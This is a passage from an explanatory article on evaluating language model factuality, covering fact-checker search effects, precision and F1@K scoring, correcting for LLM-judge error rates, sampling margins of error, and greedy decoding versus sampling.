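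When a checker doesn't have the correct answer, its verdict depends on what its search finds. One model correctly answered that Taylor Momsen played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 Grinch film. A checker that searched with only the question found nothing about Momsen and called the answer a hallucination. When the search also included the model's answer, it found a passage that named her. Su and colleagues also describe a checker that accepted a false answer when it had no useful evidence.

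### Why short texts are harder

A short text makes few claims, so each label has a larger effect on the score. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 claims, and one wrong label changes the score of a text that long by about three points, compared with fifty points for a text with two claims.

Short texts also leave out context. "In 1932" is a complete answer to "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?", but it makes no claim without the question. If there is a question, *TriQua* therefore gives it to the program that extracts the claims.

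A sentence can avoid error by being vague. After a true prompt about the symptoms of lung cancer, Lee and colleagues' largest model under greedy decoding gave the American Cancer Society's estimate that more than 228,000 Americans would be diagnosed that year, which can be checked. Under top-p, the model wrote that an oxygen mask "helps ease breathing and give patients back their strength". This sentence has no name or number to get wrong, and the filter for checkable sentences would probably discard it. If one strategy produces more such text than another, a precision score compares the strategies only on the sentences that remain.

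Precision also favors shorter texts among those that make claims. In Min and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models, both scored around 40%. Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46, so Alpaca's biographies contained roughly 7 supported facts each and Vicuna's roughly 18. Counting each fact only once removes the effect of repetition but doesn't fix this problem.

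SAFE's answer is to set a target number of facts, $K$, and to combine precision $P$ with a form of recall:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

where $S$ is the number of supported claims. Take $K = 10$. A text with two claims, both true, has perfect precision but a recall of 20%, and scores 33%. A text with eight true claims and two false ones scores 80%. The result depends heavily on $K$, and there is no obvious value for a one-sentence answer. At $K = 2$ the short text would score 100%.

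### When the judge's errors favour one side

If a judge's error rates are known, one can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe the standard method. Let $\theta$ be the true accuracy, $q_1$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The expected raw score is

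$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, a strategy that is right 50% of the time gets a raw score of 60%, which the formula corrects back to 50%. A strategy that is right 60% of the time gets a raw score of 66%. The judge's errors shrink the difference between the two strategies from ten points to six but don't change their order.

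The ranking of the two strategies can change if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose that strategy A is right 60% of the time and B 55%, but B's false statements are more plausible, so the judge accepts 50% of them, compared with 30% of A's. A's raw score is still 66%, while B's is $0.55 \times 0.9 + 0.45 \times 0.5 = 72\%$. Correcting both scores with A's error rates would increase B's incorrect lead from 6 points to 10, because the formula would put A at 60% and B at 70%.

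Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happens with real models. He measured a judge's quality as $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when judging answers by Gemma 3 12B. In such a case, a correction that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence. Fiedler compared models rather than decoding strategies, but the arithmetic is the same, so a careful comparison of greedy decoding with top-p needs human labels for a sample of outputs from each.

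### How many outputs are enough

Even a perfect judge sees only a sample of what a strategy can produce. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent outputs, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If 60 of 100 outputs are true, the 95% margin of error is 9.6 points, so the underlying rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. The margin is nearly 14 points for the difference between two strategies, each tested on 100 separate prompts. Halving a margin takes four times as many outputs.

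Several claims from one text give a less precise estimate of accuracy than the same number from different texts. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, so the claims in one biography tend to be true or false together. If $m$ claims come from each text and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the margin of error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. With five claims from each of 20 texts and a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error on an estimated accuracy of 60% rises from 9.6 to about 14 percentage points.

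Correcting for the judge's errors adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge's rates, $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, were estimated from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers labelled by people. By Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula, a corrected accuracy of 50% would still have a margin of about nine points, even if the judge marked an unlimited number of outputs.

### One greedy output against many samples

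Greedy decoding gives one output per prompt, while sampling can give any number. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared one greedy run with the average of up to 128 unrestricted sampling runs. The last column shows the gap between the best and worst sampling runs.

| Model and test | Greedy | Average of samples | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, general knowledge | 47.8 | 50.7 | 2.8 |
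| Yi 1.5 9B, general knowledge | 65.5 | 64.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, school mathematics | 84.5 | 83.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2 7B, school mathematics | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.3 |
| Yi 1.5 9B, programming | 55.5 | 36.4 | 27.5 |

The average score across sampling runs estimates what a user who asks once can expect. A single run is a poor substitute, because two researchers who each ran Yi once on the programming test could have reported scores 27 points apart. Picking the best run is even worse. Greedy decoding led by only 0.7 points for GPT-4 Turbo, so a lucky sampling run could easily have scored higher.

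Scoring only the best of several sampled answers to each question favours sampling even more. If each sampled answer has a 20% chance of being right, ten attempts include at least one right answer 89% of the time, but a user who asks once still gets a wrong answer 80% of the time. Song and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama 2 7B, a weak model, solved 97.7% of the school mathematics problems when the best of 256 attempts counted. They treat best-of-many accuracy as a separate question because it matters in practice only if something can recognise the right answer.

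One of their examples concerns a boy who has paid $60 for ten karate classes and wants to know how many he can miss before the cost exceeds $10 per class. Qwen2 7B gave the right answer, four, with greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. Counting only the best sample would make the two strategies look equal. Checking only the final number would also miss the faulty reasoning in the greedy answer. The model worked out that each class cost six dollars and then subtracted that six from the ten classes.

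Repeating the greedy run adds almost nothing, because under fixed conditions, as *The Token Not Taken* notes, the output stays the same. More prompts are the only way to learn more about it. Massarelli and colleagues generated three texts per prompt for each random strategy and averaged the results. The fairest comparison uses the same prompts for both strategies. If $g_i$ is 1 when the greedy answer to prompt $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{s}_i$ is the share of sampled answers to that prompt that are right, the estimated difference over $n$ prompts is

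$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g_i - \bar{s}_i\right).$$

Because both strategies use the same prompts, an easy or difficult set affects both, and the margin of error on the difference between them is usually smaller than with separate prompts.
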